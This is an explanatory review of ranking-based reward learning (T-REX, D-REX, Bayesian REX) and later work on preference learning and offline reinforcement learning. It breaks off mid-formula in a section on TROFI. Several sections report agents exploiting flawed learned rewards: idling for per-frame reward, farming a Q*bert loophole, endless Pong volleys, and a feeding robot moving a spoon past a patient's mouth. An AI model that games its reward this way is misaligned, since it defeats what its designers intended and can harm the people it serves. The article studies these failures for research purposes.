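# The influence of Daniel S. Brown's ranking-based reward learning on preference learning and RLHF

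## Three methods for learning rewards from ranked demonstrations, 2019–2020

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward function scores each state it reaches, and training adjusts the agent's policy (the rule it uses to choose actions) to increase the total score. One attempt at the task is called a trajectory, and its total score is called its return. This works well when someone can write down the reward function, as with the points in a video game, but for many tasks nobody can. Reward learning instead tries to infer the function from people's demonstrations of the task or their judgements about which of two attempts went better.

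In 2019 and 2020, Daniel S. Brown, a computer scientist then at the University of Texas at Austin, and his colleagues published three methods for learning reward functions from demonstrations, using trajectories ranked from worse to better. They aimed to train agents that outperform the people or programs they learned from. Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX) uses a ranking that someone supplies. Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX) automatically generates ranked trajectories from unranked demonstrations. Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX) estimates how uncertain the learned reward is.

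The recipe resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which researchers use human comparisons to train a reward model, a neural network that approximates the unknown reward function, and then use the reward model to train a policy. Developers later used RLHF on language models. How much Brown's work influenced that use depends on what counts as influence. Later researchers can reuse a method more or less as published, adapt an idea or finding to a different setting, use a method as a baseline for their own, or cite it as background. A citation count combines all four, though a passing mention is much weaker evidence of influence than a borrowed algorithm.

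### The demonstrator as a ceiling

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. The policy therefore learns the demonstrator's mistakes too. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward function from the demonstrator's behaviour and trains a new policy to maximise it. In principle, this policy can outperform the demonstrator, because a person who steers a robot arm clumsily may still have a clear goal.

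In practice, IRL algorithms typically lose this advantage, as Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) argued in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. The algorithms look for a reward function under which the demonstrations appear close to optimal, so if the demonstrator is mediocre, they favour reward functions that make mediocre play close to optimal. The problem also has degenerate solutions, such as a reward of zero everywhere, which makes any behaviour optimal. Ranking one demonstration above another is enough to rule that solution out.

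By 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues had already trained neural-network reward models from comparisons in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their system ran three processes in parallel. The agent practised, using the current reward model as its reward. The system selected pairs of one- to two-second clips from that practice, and a person chose the better clip in each pair. The reward model trained on all the choices collected so far. With 700 human comparisons, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on most of the simulated robotics tasks tested. Results on Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed.

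In a side experiment that mattered a good deal for later work, Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, and the agents did poorly. As an agent improves, it reaches situations that the early clips never covered, where the reward model can be badly wrong. On Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless volleys. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people have to keep giving feedback throughout training.

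### T-REX

T-REX goes against that advice by learning a reward function once from a fixed set of ranked demonstrations, then training a policy with no further human input. Brown and colleagues wrote that their method builds on Christiano's, and the loss function is essentially the same. They changed the source of the comparisons and tested whether the learned reward could train an agent to outperform the best demonstration.

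Suppose trajectory B ranks above trajectory A. The reward network scores every state in each and adds up the scores, giving predicted returns R(A) and R(B). The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons from 1952, converts these into a probability:

P(B preferred to A) = exp R(B) / [exp R(A) + exp R(B)]

The loss for the pair is −log P, and training minimises the total over all ranked pairs. If the network predicts a return of 2 for A and 3 for B, then P is 0.731 and the loss is 0.313. If it predicts them the wrong way round, P drops to 0.269 and the loss rises to 1.313. The loss depends only on the difference between the two returns, so adding 10 to both does not change it.

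Adding a constant to the reward of every frame shifts the returns of two equal-length segments by the same amount, so comparing the segments cannot determine whether an uneventful frame should have a slightly positive or slightly negative reward. The constant can matter a lot for the agent that later trains on the reward. An agent can often prolong an episode, and if every frame's reward is positive, it can accumulate a high return just by staying alive. On Atari, Brown and colleagues passed the learned reward through a sigmoid, whose output always lies between 0 and 1, so every frame's reward was positive.

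The Atari experiments used twelve demonstrations per game. To vary their quality, the researchers partly trained an agent on the true game score, saved it at intervals, and recorded one full playthrough from each saved version. They ranked the demonstrations by true score but hid the score display from the reward network. Twelve demonstrations give only 66 pairs, which is very little data for a network that takes raw screen images as input, so T-REX trains on 6,000 pairs of short segments instead. To make each pair, it picks two demonstrations, cuts a segment of 50 to 100 observations from each, and labels the segment from the higher-ranked demonstration as better. Some of these labels must be wrong, because a dull stretch of a good demonstration can be ranked above the best moment of a bad one.

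The researchers also required that the segment from the better game start no earlier in play than the segment from the worse one. This worked better than sampling without this rule, probably in part because it favours reward functions that rise as the game progresses. In Enduro, a racing game, training on short segments produced an agent that scored nothing, so the network trained instead on whole games with some frames removed.

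The agents then trained for 50 million frames on the learned reward. The table shows their true game scores and the results of a second experiment in which paid workers supplied the rankings.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true-score ranking | Accuracy of human ranking | T-REX, human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 63.0% | 3,457.2 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 88.1% | 253.2 |
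| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 58.6% | 0.03 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 77.6% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | 79.6% | −13.0 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | 75.9% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | 80.4% | 655.3 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | 84.7% | 1,005.3 |

When the demonstrations were ranked by their true scores, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four of them. The exception was Hero, a maze game with several competing objectives, where T-REX scored 0 and the best demonstration scored 13,235. A cloning method trained on the same demonstrations scored below the average demonstration in every game.

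For each game, Brown and colleagues trained three agents from different random starting points and reported the best agent's average score over 30 plays. These scores fairly represent what the method can reach but overstate what a single run would typically give.

The researchers also checked the learned reward directly, by comparing predicted and true returns on trajectories much better than any demonstration. The two agreed well for Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, and poorly for Hero, Pong and Q*bert. On Pong the learned reward favoured long games with no clear winner, much like the endless volleys that Christiano and colleagues had seen when they collected comparisons only at the start. On Q*bert the agent found a repeatable way to lure an enemy called Coily off the edge of the board, which none of the demonstrations showed. Of the seven games where scores rose,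 Pong and Q*bert are therefore little evidence that the method extrapolated the demonstrators' intent, while the other five are much better evidence.

In a harder test, T-REX learned from human rankings. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk watched pairs of games and picked the better one, with six votes on each pair. Brown and colleagues reported that the labels were 63% to 88% accurate, although their appendix lists 58.6% for Enduro. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. It failed again on Hero, and also on Pong and Enduro, where the labels were only slightly more accurate than chance. In another test, human novices provided the demonstrations. T-REX beat the best human game in Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but not in Montezuma's Revenge or Ms Pacman.

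Results on simulated robots were similar. Two of the three, HalfCheetah and Hopper, travelled further than their best demonstration at every level of demonstration quality. The third, Ant, travelled 7.34 units when it learned from the better of its two sets of demonstrations, compared with 54.64 for the best demonstration. The researchers also tried ranking the demonstrations on these tasks without judges, using the order in which the learning agent had produced them and assuming that later attempts were better. The results were mostly comparable.

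*Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) had combined demonstrations with comparisons of the Christiano type, collected during training. Brown and colleagues pointed out that this earlier system beat its best demonstration in only three of nine games, despite using about 3,400 comparisons to T-REX's 66. But its demonstrations were on average 38 times better than those given to T-REX, which made them harder to beat. Of the seven games with scores for both systems, T-REX scored higher in three and the earlier system in four. The case for T-REX rests more on how little feedback it needs, and how poor the demonstrations can be, than on how well it plays.

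### D-REX

Ranking demonstrations takes effort, and many recorded demonstrations are unranked. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) found a way to generate rankings from such demonstrations. They also proved a theorem on when a learner is guaranteed to outperform the demonstrator.

D-REX first trains a policy to imitate the demonstrator. It then runs that policy with added noise, so that with probability ε the agent acts at random instead of following the policy. For Atari, the researchers recorded 20 games at each of five noise levels, from 0.02 up to 1, where every action is random. They ranked the 100 games by noise level, with the least noisy ranked best, and used T-REX to learn a reward from the ranking and train a policy on it. The idea is that whatever becomes less common in the games as noise increases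 is probably something the demonstrator was trying to achieve.

D-REX relies on the assumptions that the clone plays better than chance and that more noise makes it play worse. The researchers tested the second assumption and found that scores fell almost steadily as ε rose. Unlike T-REX, D-REX needs a record of the demonstrator's actions to build the clone.

The best of three training runs beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, which comprised two simulated robots and seven Atari games. In Breakout the agent scored 94.7 against the best demonstration's 59, and in Beam Rider it scored 7,220 against 2,216. Pong was the exception, where the agent scored −9.5, the plain clone 8.6 and the best demonstration 14. On Q*bert the agent scored 22,543.8 against 850 by exploiting a known loophole that yields almost unlimited points. Brown and colleagues calculated an average gain of 39%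 over the best demonstration across the Atari games, excluding Q*bert.

They also tested whether the agents had simply learned to stay alive, by comparing them with a control agent whose only reward was one point per time step. D-REX beat the control in every game but Pong. On Enduro and Seaquest, where an idle player can survive indefinitely, the control scored 0 and 1, while D-REX scored 247.9 and 801. The learned reward therefore contains more than a survival bonus. But the control also beat the best demonstration in three of the seven games (Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert) without learning anything from the demonstrations, so in those games, at least, outscoring the demonstrator is weak evidence that an agent has learned what the demonstrator was trying to do.

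For each Atari game, Brown and colleagues added four training recordings in which the player does nothing, and ranked them below everything else. Without these, the learned reward function often gave a small reward for each frame, and some agents stayed at the start screen to collect it. They acknowledged that this adds some human knowledge to a method that otherwise needs none beyond the demonstrations.

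### Bayesian REX

T-REX and D-REX each learn one reward function and give no measure of how far to trust it. Many different reward functions can fit the same 66 comparisons, and some may reward quite different behaviour. Bayesian methods deal with this by drawing a large sample of reward functions, each appearing in proportion to how well it fits the evidence and any prior assumptions. Computation time was the obstacle, because standard Bayesian IRL has to solve a complete reinforcement-learning problem for every candidate reward function, which for an Atari game meant more than ten hours of training per sample.

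Brown and Niekum's December 2019 workshop paper, *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, avoided the obstacle by scoring each candidate reward function only on the Bradley–Terry probability it assigns to the observed rankings, which can be computed without reinforcement learning. The full paper on this method, called Bayesian REX, was Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*.

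A second step makes the computation fast. The researchers first train a network to turn each game screen into 64 numbers, or features. It learns them from the T-REX loss together with side tasks such as predicting the next state or guessing how far apart in time two frames are. Then they freeze the network, except for a last layer that assigns a weight to each feature. The reward for a state s becomes

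R(s) = w · φ(s)

where φ(s) is the list of features and w the list of weights. Because this is linear, the return of a trajectory is w multiplied by the sum of its features, and the computer has to work out that sum only once per demonstration. Testing a new w then takes a few small multiplications. The sampler makes a small random change to w, compares how well the old and new weights explain the rankings, and keeps the change with a probability that depends on the comparison. With 66 comparisons it produced 100,000 reward functions in about five minutes on a laptop.

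The same shortcut works for evaluating a policy. Averaging the policy's summed features over a hundred runs and multiplying the average by each sampled w gives 100,000 estimates of the policy's return. Their mean is the expected performance. Their 5th percentile is a cautious lower bound because, according to the sample, the true value has a 95% chance of being higher.

Bayesian REX was competitive with T-REX for training agents. Given the same twelve demonstrations per game, agents trained on the average of the sampled rewards beat the best demonstration in all five Atari games tested. Its more original use was detecting policies that exploit the learned reward. On Beam Rider, Brown and colleagues evaluated a policy that does nothing. It survives for 99,994 steps, until the emulator times out, and scores 0. Its mean predicted return was 102.5, well above the 57.6 of the best policy that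 actually played, so choosing by the mean would have favored the idle policy. But the 5th percentile of its predicted return was −1557.1, compared with 31.5 for the other policy. This low value showed that the sampled reward functions gave widely different values to doing nothing for so long.

The results for Breakout were less clear. The policy trained on the single most probable reward function played very well, with a true score of 401, but its 5th percentile was −370.2. The idle policy, which never releases the ball, had a 5th percentile of 1.0, so this measure rated the much stronger policy as the riskier one. This is probably because the best demonstration had scored only 32, so the ranking did not show whether breaking the upper rows of bricks was desirable. A low bound can mean that a policy is exploiting the reward, or only that it has reached states that do not appear in the demonstrations,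 and the bound alone does not distinguish the two.

The researchers fixed this by adding one game from each of the two policies, ranking the good one above all twelve demonstrations and the idle one below them, and running the sampler again. The good policy's 5th percentile rose to 289.1 and the idle policy's fell to −13.5. The fix relied on judging behaviour produced by a trained agent, as Christiano and colleagues had recommended in 2017, though here two trajectories were enough.

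On Seaquest, the bound wrongly made the idle policy look like the safe choice. That policy had a mean of 2,471.6 and a 5th percentile of 842.5, while the best real players had 5th percentiles of around 25. After the researchers added one ranked segment of idling, the idle policy's 5th percentile dropped to −578.2. This correction depended on someone thinking to test the idle policy. Brown and colleagues stated that the bounds hold only if the features are good, the sampler has explored widely enough and the preferences are accurate.

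## Tests of the claim to outperform the demonstrator, 2019–2026

### When a learner is guaranteed to do better

The Atari scores showed that an agent can outscore its demonstrators, but not when to expect it. In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues proved a condition under which it must happen. They assumed a learned reward of the linear form later used in Bayesian REX, with feature weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The true reward may differ from the learned one by some error in each state. The learned policy then has a higher expected return than the average demonstration if

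J(optimal) − J(demonstrations) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖∞ / (1 − γ)

J is the return under the true reward, so the left side is how far the average demonstration falls short of the best possible policy. The discount factor γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less, so a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ). ‖ε‖∞ is the largest reward error in any state. Each feature has a discounted total over time under the learned policy and another under the optimal one, and ε_Φ is the largest difference between the two totals for any feature.

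The proof bounds how far the learned policy can fall short of the optimal one. Differences in the features the two policies collect account for at most ε_Φ of this shortfall. Reward errors add the most when the learned reward is too low at every step of the optimal policy and too high at every step of the learned one, which explains the factor of 2. If these losses together are smaller than the demonstrator's own shortfall, the learned policy outperforms the demonstrator.

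With a discount factor of 0.99, 1/(1 − γ) is 100, so an error of 0.01 per state requires the demonstrator to fall more than 2 units of return short of the optimum. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, and many mediocre demonstrators are more than 2 units short. But an error of 0.5 in a single state raises the requirement to more than 100 units, which no demonstrator can meet, even if no one has ever visited that state. A network trained on twelve games could easily have an error that large on a screen that was not in its training data.

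The ε_Φ term drops out if reinforcement learning finds the best policy for the learned reward, because that policy scores at least as high on the learned reward as the truly optimal policy does. This leaves only the reward error, though the paper does not take this step. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so agents can beat their demonstrators even when it fails. Nobody can check the condition in advance, because both sides depend on the true reward.

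Brown and colleagues argued that rankings help because they rule out many of the reward functions that would otherwise fit the evidence. In their example, an agent can move to any of three states and the expert always picks the first. Ordinary IRL can assign a reward of 1 to the first state and 0 to the other two, even if one of those is far worse than the other. If the first state later becomes unreachable, the agent has no reason to avoid the worst one. A ranking of all three states would show which one to avoid. More generally, each comparison eliminates every set of reward weights that contradicts it. Under some simplifying assumptions, a random comparison eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidates, so seven comparisons are enough to eliminate 99% of them.

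Ruling out 99% of the candidate reward functions can still leave a large error. D-REX's Atari network ended in 64 features, and a 64-dimensional ball that loses 99% of its volume still has 93% of its radius. Brown and colleagues also acknowledged that nobody can draw comparisons at random from all the true ones, and they used noise injection as a substitute. Pairs from one ranking are also largely redundant. Of T-REX's 66 pairs, the 11 comparisons between neighbours imply the other 55.

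### The dispute over noise and performance

D-REX ranks trajectories by how much noise was added to the policy that produced them. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, objected that it uses only the order of the noise levels, not their size. They showed that for three trajectories, with the predicted returns of the best and worst held fixed, the D-REX loss is always lowest when the middle return is exactly halfway between them. D-REX therefore treats noise levels of 0, 1 and 100% the same as 0, 50 and 100%, although a policy with 1% noise should perform almost as well as one with none.

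This is right about the loss function but overstates the practical problem. The proof assumes the middle return can be set freely, but the network computes it by adding up scores for individual states. A run with 1% noise passes through nearly the same states as a clean run, so its predicted return cannot differ much. Brown and colleagues had also used the size of the gap in their simulated robot experiments, where they discarded pairs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3.

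Chen and colleagues added noise to trained agents on five Atari games and five simulated robots to measure how performance falls as noise increases. Returns followed an S-shaped curve whose position and steepness varied from task to task. A sigmoid with four adjustable parameters fitted the data with an average R² of 0.996, compared with 0.812 under D-REX's assumption. The Atari results are weak evidence because those experiments used only five noise levels, and four parameters can fit almost any smooth decline through five points. The robot experiments are a better test because they used 20 levels each.

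Their alternative, self-supervised reward regression (SSRR), estimates the curve and trains the reward to match it:

1. Run adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) on the demonstrations. AIRL trains a reward function to tell the demonstrations apart from a policy's behaviour, while the policy trains to score well on that function. This yields a rough reward and a policy.
2. Run the policy at many noise levels and score each trajectory with the rough reward.
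3. Fit a sigmoid to these scores, which smooths out the rough reward's mistakes and gives an expected return σ(η) for each noise level η.
4. Train a new reward network so that its total over each trajectory is as close as possible to σ(η), using squared error. Then train a policy on the new reward.

The rough reward can be unreliable on noisy behaviour absent from its training data, so Chen and colleagues also injected noise into the policy during step 1, in a variant called Noisy-AIRL. The table compares SSRR using Noisy-AIRL with D-REX. The correlations are between learned and true returns, and the last column shows the results of training with D-REX's loss on SSRR's trajectories.

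| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX return | SSRR return | D-REX correlation | SSRR correlation | D-REX correlation on SSRR's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 | 0.845 | 0.941 | 0.860 |
| Hopper | 1,253 | 1,574 | 3,298 | −0.023 | 0.940 | 0.880 |
| Ant | 1,202 | 2,185 | 3,944 | 0.621 | 0.970 | 0.199 |

SSRR's returns were 76% to 110% higher than D-REX's. The paper's introduction gives D-REX's correlation on Hopper as 0.797, which is the result for D-REX trained on plain AIRL trajectories. With SSRR's better trajectories, D-REX's loss produced a correlation of 0.880, so most of the improvement in correlation on Hopper came from the trajectories. On Ant, those trajectories made D-REX much worse, so the regression step mattered there.

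These results also support Brown's original claim. Chen and colleagues, a separate group at Georgia Tech, ran D-REX on three tasks, and it beat the best demonstration in all of them. They had switched off the rule that ends a Hopper or Ant run when the robot falls, so a reward for merely staying upright would not have been enough. However, the returns are best cases for both methods, because the group trained policies only on whichever of five learned rewards correlated best with the true reward. A user without the true reward could not make that choice.

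They also taught a robot arm a topspin table-tennis stroke from five deliberately imperfect demonstrations. The arm succeeded in 75% of its attempts, and its successful shots were 32% faster than the demonstrations.

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay's *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (2021) replaced the noise with other ways of making a policy worse, such as giving it fewer demonstrations or a smaller network. On HalfCheetah, the best version scored 8,022, compared with 1,246 for the best demonstration. On Ant, every version scored about 950, below even the average demonstration (1,298), although one learned reward had a correlation of 0.94 with the true reward.

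### Accurate predictions and bad behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues, including Brown, studied failures of this kind systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They defined reward misidentification as learning a reward that predicts held-out comparisons well but produces bad behaviour when a policy is optimised for it.

Their main experiment gave reward learning favourable conditions. For each task they trained an expert on the true reward and ran it with six levels of random noise, from none to completely random, as in D-REX. This produced 324 trajectories and 52,326 pairs, almost 800 times as many as the 66 in T-REX's Atari experiments. They labelled the pairs using the true reward instead of the noise levels, so the labels contained no mistakes, and the network's input included all the information needed to determine the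 true reward. The trajectories also included noise-free runs by the expert, so the agents only had to match their best demonstrations, not outperform them.

In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In the other two tasks, a simulated robot feeds a patient with a spoon or scratches an itch on the patient's arm. The success rates are averages over three training runs.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
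|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the bad policy a higher score than the good one (45.0 against 3.4 on Reacher). The fault was therefore in the learned reward, which wrongly rated the agents' behaviour as excellent, and not in the reinforcement learning.

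The Reacher arm folded up and spun. Fast rotation correlated slightly with high reward in the training data, so the agent got a large score by spinning much faster than in any training trajectory. In Feeding, nearly all the trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward moving the spoon in one direction instead of reducing its distance to the mouth, so the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. The Itch Scratching robot flailed because the network put too much weight on the movement of two joints.

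Theorem 1 gives reason to expect this weakness. Validation accuracy measures errors on held-out trajectories similar to the training data, while the theorem's guarantee depends on the worst error anywhere, and training a policy pushes the policy towards states where the learned reward is too high. In some of the experiments, reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse behaviour than models with 98.5%. Developers therefore cannot use validation accuracy to tell whether a learned reward is safe to optimise.

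Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions to find out what makes misidentification worse:

- **Irrelevant inputs.** Removing inputs that had no bearing on the true reward greatly improved Reacher. It did not help Feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which does matter.
- **Noisy labels.** Simulated users who sometimes chose the worse trajectory mislabelled fewer than 3% of the pairs. Held-out accuracy stayed high, but the policies got much worse.
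- **Missing information.** In a separate Feeding test, success was 97% when the reward model could observe the food and 4% when it could not. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food.
- **Complicated goals.** More data and larger networks did not rescue Itch Scratching. Performance improved sharply once the researchers added an input stating whether a scratch had occurred.

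HalfCheetah was an exception. With 7,140 or more comparisons, its learned reward agreed reasonably well with the true one, as it had in the T-REX paper. Tien and colleagues attributed this to the simplicity of the task, whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. HalfCheetah was also one of the two robots used to test D-REX, which limits how far the early robot results generalise.

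They recommended using training data that covers more situations, and asking for new comparisons as the agent learns, much as Christiano and colleagues had advised in 2017. In a preliminary trial of the second idea, they took ten trajectories from the latest policy in each of 50 rounds, labelled them against each other and against the old ones, and continued training. The reward model still predicted comparisons well, but the policy still performed badly. Penalising the agent for straying from the training data made matters worse, because the agent learned to exploit the penalty too.

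### A three-action counterexample

Tien and colleagues used the same comparison model as T-REX and blamed the data and the inputs. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues criticised the T-REX objective itself in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (May 2026). Their method must be given a limit on how far each demonstrator's return can fall short of the optimum. It keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator is within its limit, so adding demonstrators can shrink this set but not enlarge it. They constructed an example in which their method identifies the best action and the T-REX objective does not.

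An agent acts once, choosing from three actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1, and actions 2 and 3 give 0. A good demonstrator always takes action 1 and a bad one always takes action 3. Two middling demonstrators take action 1 with probability ρ and action 2 otherwise. With ρ = 0.01, the expected returns are 1 for the good demonstrator, 0.01 for each middling one and 0 for the bad one. The learner receives three comparisons, each ranking one of the other demonstrators above the bad one. Rewards cannot be negative and must add up to 1.

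Action 3 gets no reward, since giving it any would only worsen the fit. Let t be the reward for action 1, which leaves 1 − t for action 2. A middling demonstrator's predicted return is 0.01t + 0.99(1 − t), or 0.99 − 0.98t, and the T-REX objective is to maximise

L(t) = 2 log σ(0.99 − 0.98t) + log σ(t)

where σ is the logistic function. L falls steadily from −1.33 at t = 0 to −1.69 at t = 1. The learner therefore picks t = 0 and gives all the reward to action 2, which is worth nothing. The two comparisons that favour action 2 outweigh the one that favours action 1.

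The example leaves out the comparisons between the good demonstrator and the two middling ones, which T-REX would normally include because it forms pairs from the whole ranking. The paper does not test the effect of including them, but it can be calculated. The two extra comparisons add 2 log σ(0.99(2t − 1)) to the objective. At t = 1, the slope of the original objective is −0.706 and the slope of the new term is 1.073, for a total of 0.367. Because the new objective is concave, its slope is even greater at smaller values of t, so the maximum is now at t = 1, where all the reward goes to action 1.

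A complete ranking does not always prevent the error. With six bad demonstrators instead of one, there are so many comparisons against them that action 2 again gets more reward than action 1. This result depends on the rule that rewards add up to 1. T-REX has no such rule, and if its rewards can grow without limit, the best fit to a complete and correct ranking puts every pair in the right order. The objective can therefore produce this error when comparisons are missing, or when they are lopsided and something limits the size of the rewards. Kim and colleagues' method also uses more information in this example, because the good demonstrator's stated limit is 0, which is equivalent to labeling it optimal.

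Kim and colleagues have a stronger argument in cases where demonstrators are equally good overall but good at different things, so that no ranking exists. They tested this in a grid world with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the optimal policy's shortfall under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes that demonstrators choose better actions more often, the shortfall barely changed (0.564 to 0.550). They left out the ranking method, saying that it needs an ordering and had performed worse, but gave no figures.

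Their language-model experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, on arithmetic problems that require a chain of one to five calls to tools such as "add" or "divide". Each of five demonstrators could use one tool correctly and made dummy calls for the rest. The researchers trained the model to score responses and measured how often it scored the correct response above one with at most one wrong call. Their method averaged 70.2%, with accuracy rising from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with all five. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32.3%, worse than the 50% expected from giving every response the same score. The experiment had no ranking baseline, so it does not show how T-REX or D-REX would compare.

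## Uptake in offline and preference-based reinforcement learning, 2021–2026

T-REX can learn a reward without any trials in the environment, but the original version then needed trials to train the policy. Trials are easy to run in an Atari emulator but slow or dangerous with a real robot. Offline reinforcement learning avoids them by training the policy on a fixed dataset. Its algorithms normally need a reward for every recorded step, which a T-REX reward network can supply.

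### Choosing comparisons from recorded data

Brown worked on this combination himself. Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021), in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, presented a first version at a workshop. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, extended it under the name OPRL. The method works as follows:

1. Train several reward networks on a few randomly chosen comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry loss and different random starting weights.
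2. Draw many candidate pairs of segments from the dataset and let each network predict the winner. If a fraction p of the networks picks the first segment, their disagreement is p(1 − p), which is 0 when they all agree and 0.25 when they split evenly.
3. Ask a person about the pair with the most disagreement, add the answer to the training data, retrain the networks and repeat.
4. Use the learned reward to label every step in the dataset, and run an offline algorithm on the result.

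Christiano and colleagues had already used disagreement to choose comparisons in 2017, but their candidates came from the agent's latest practice.

Before testing OPRL, Shin and colleagues checked whether the usual benchmarks could reveal a bad reward. They took 17 datasets from D4RL, a standard collection for offline reinforcement learning, and replaced every reward with zero or the dataset's average reward. The table shows some of the resulting scores. "Medium" data comes from a partly trained agent.

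| Dataset | True reward | Constant reward | Zero reward | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | −285.8 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 467.8 | 511.1 | 493.1 | −285.8 |
| Maze2D, medium-sized maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |

On the first three datasets, the true reward helped little or not at all. The algorithm, advantage-weighted regression, copies the recorded actions and gives more weight to those that turned out better than expected. If every reward is zero, all the weights are equal and the algorithm reduces to behavioural cloning. A high score on such a dataset therefore doesn't show that the learned reward is good. The expert HalfCheetah result has another weakness, because the algorithm did far worse there than on medium data whichever reward it used.

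The maze data records an agent travelling between random points, so copying it does not lead to any particular goal. For their main tests, Shin and colleagues kept the five of the 17 datasets where trivial rewards did clearly worse than the true one. They compared OPRL with a baseline they labelled T-REX, which used the same offline training but chose comparisons at random. Simulated judges answered according to the true reward. Choosing comparisons by disagreement produced better policies than random choice on four of the five datasets.

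The mazes are the most convincing cases. In the smaller one, a constant reward would score about 13 on this scale, while random comparisons scored 78.2 and OPRL scored 93.5. In the larger one, both trivial rewards did worse than a random policy, while random comparisons scored 71.6 and OPRL scored 86.4. These results took only 10 to 15 comparisons. The kitchen-robot and HalfCheetah datasets are weaker tests because a trivial reward would score 75 and 80 on them. In a traffic simulation, random comparisons scored higher than disagreement, 110.1 to 89.0, although the paper's discussion says that disagreement did better on all five datasets. Each figure is an average of only three runs.

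OPRL could also produce behaviour that was rare in its data. From 1,000 random attempts at controlling a pole on a cart, it learned to keep the pole upright and in view for 111 of 200 steps, compared with 23 in the recordings. With different preferences, it learned from the same data to spin the pole anticlockwise for 190 steps, compared with 72. OPRL thus extrapolated beyond the average demonstration without any practice, although the paper does not report the best recorded attempt.

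The text describes T-REX's use as a baseline and cites it as one of several precedents for the comparison model. Because Brown is an author of both versions, this is better evidence that he continued his own work than that others adopted it.

### Misleading correlations in fixed data

Tien and colleagues studied reward networks that rely on something that merely accompanies success. This problem is harder to detect with a fixed dataset because the agent cannot try new behaviour that would break the correlation. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid-world tasks to test for it. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. If the recorded agents walk straight to the goal and stop there, still water predicts success. A network that learns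 to reward still water will reward an agent for stopping anywhere.

Their remedy, IMPEC, builds a complete ranking of selected trajectories. It picks the trajectory whose place in the ranking should reveal most about the reward network's weights, then finds that place by comparing it with trajectories already ranked. Each placement yields a preference label between that trajectory and every other one in the list. Twelve trajectories, for instance, contain 66 pairs, but sorting them by repeated halving takes at most 33 questions. However, one wrong answer can misplace a trajectory and produce many wrong labels. The experiments used little noise, and the paper lists sensitivity to noise as a possible limitation.

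With the same number of comparisons, IMPEC averaged 17.65 on a task with lava to avoid, against 8.70 for ordinary preference learning. On the simplest task it averaged 18.13 against 12.90. It had the highest average in five of the six tasks, and every method did poorly on the sixth. The evidence is modest, with five runs per task and p-values that Chen, Toyer and Shkurti call not particularly strong. Only the reward learning was offline; the agents then trained in the environment. The paper cites Tien and colleagues as background on causal confusion but none of the three REX papers, even though IMPEC also learns from a full ranking.

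### TROFI

The clearest reuse of T-REX is *TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025), from the video game company Electronic Arts and the University of Florence. Game studios record large amounts of play from people of very different skill, but usually have no reward function for the behaviour they want. *TROFI* trains a T-REX reward network on a ranked part of such a dataset, keeping T-REX's loss function and its use of short segments. It then uses the network to label the whole dataset with rewards and trains a policy with TD3+BC, an existing offline algorithm.

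TD3+BC learns a value function Q(s, a), which estimates the future reward after taking action a in state s. It trains the policy to maximise

λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

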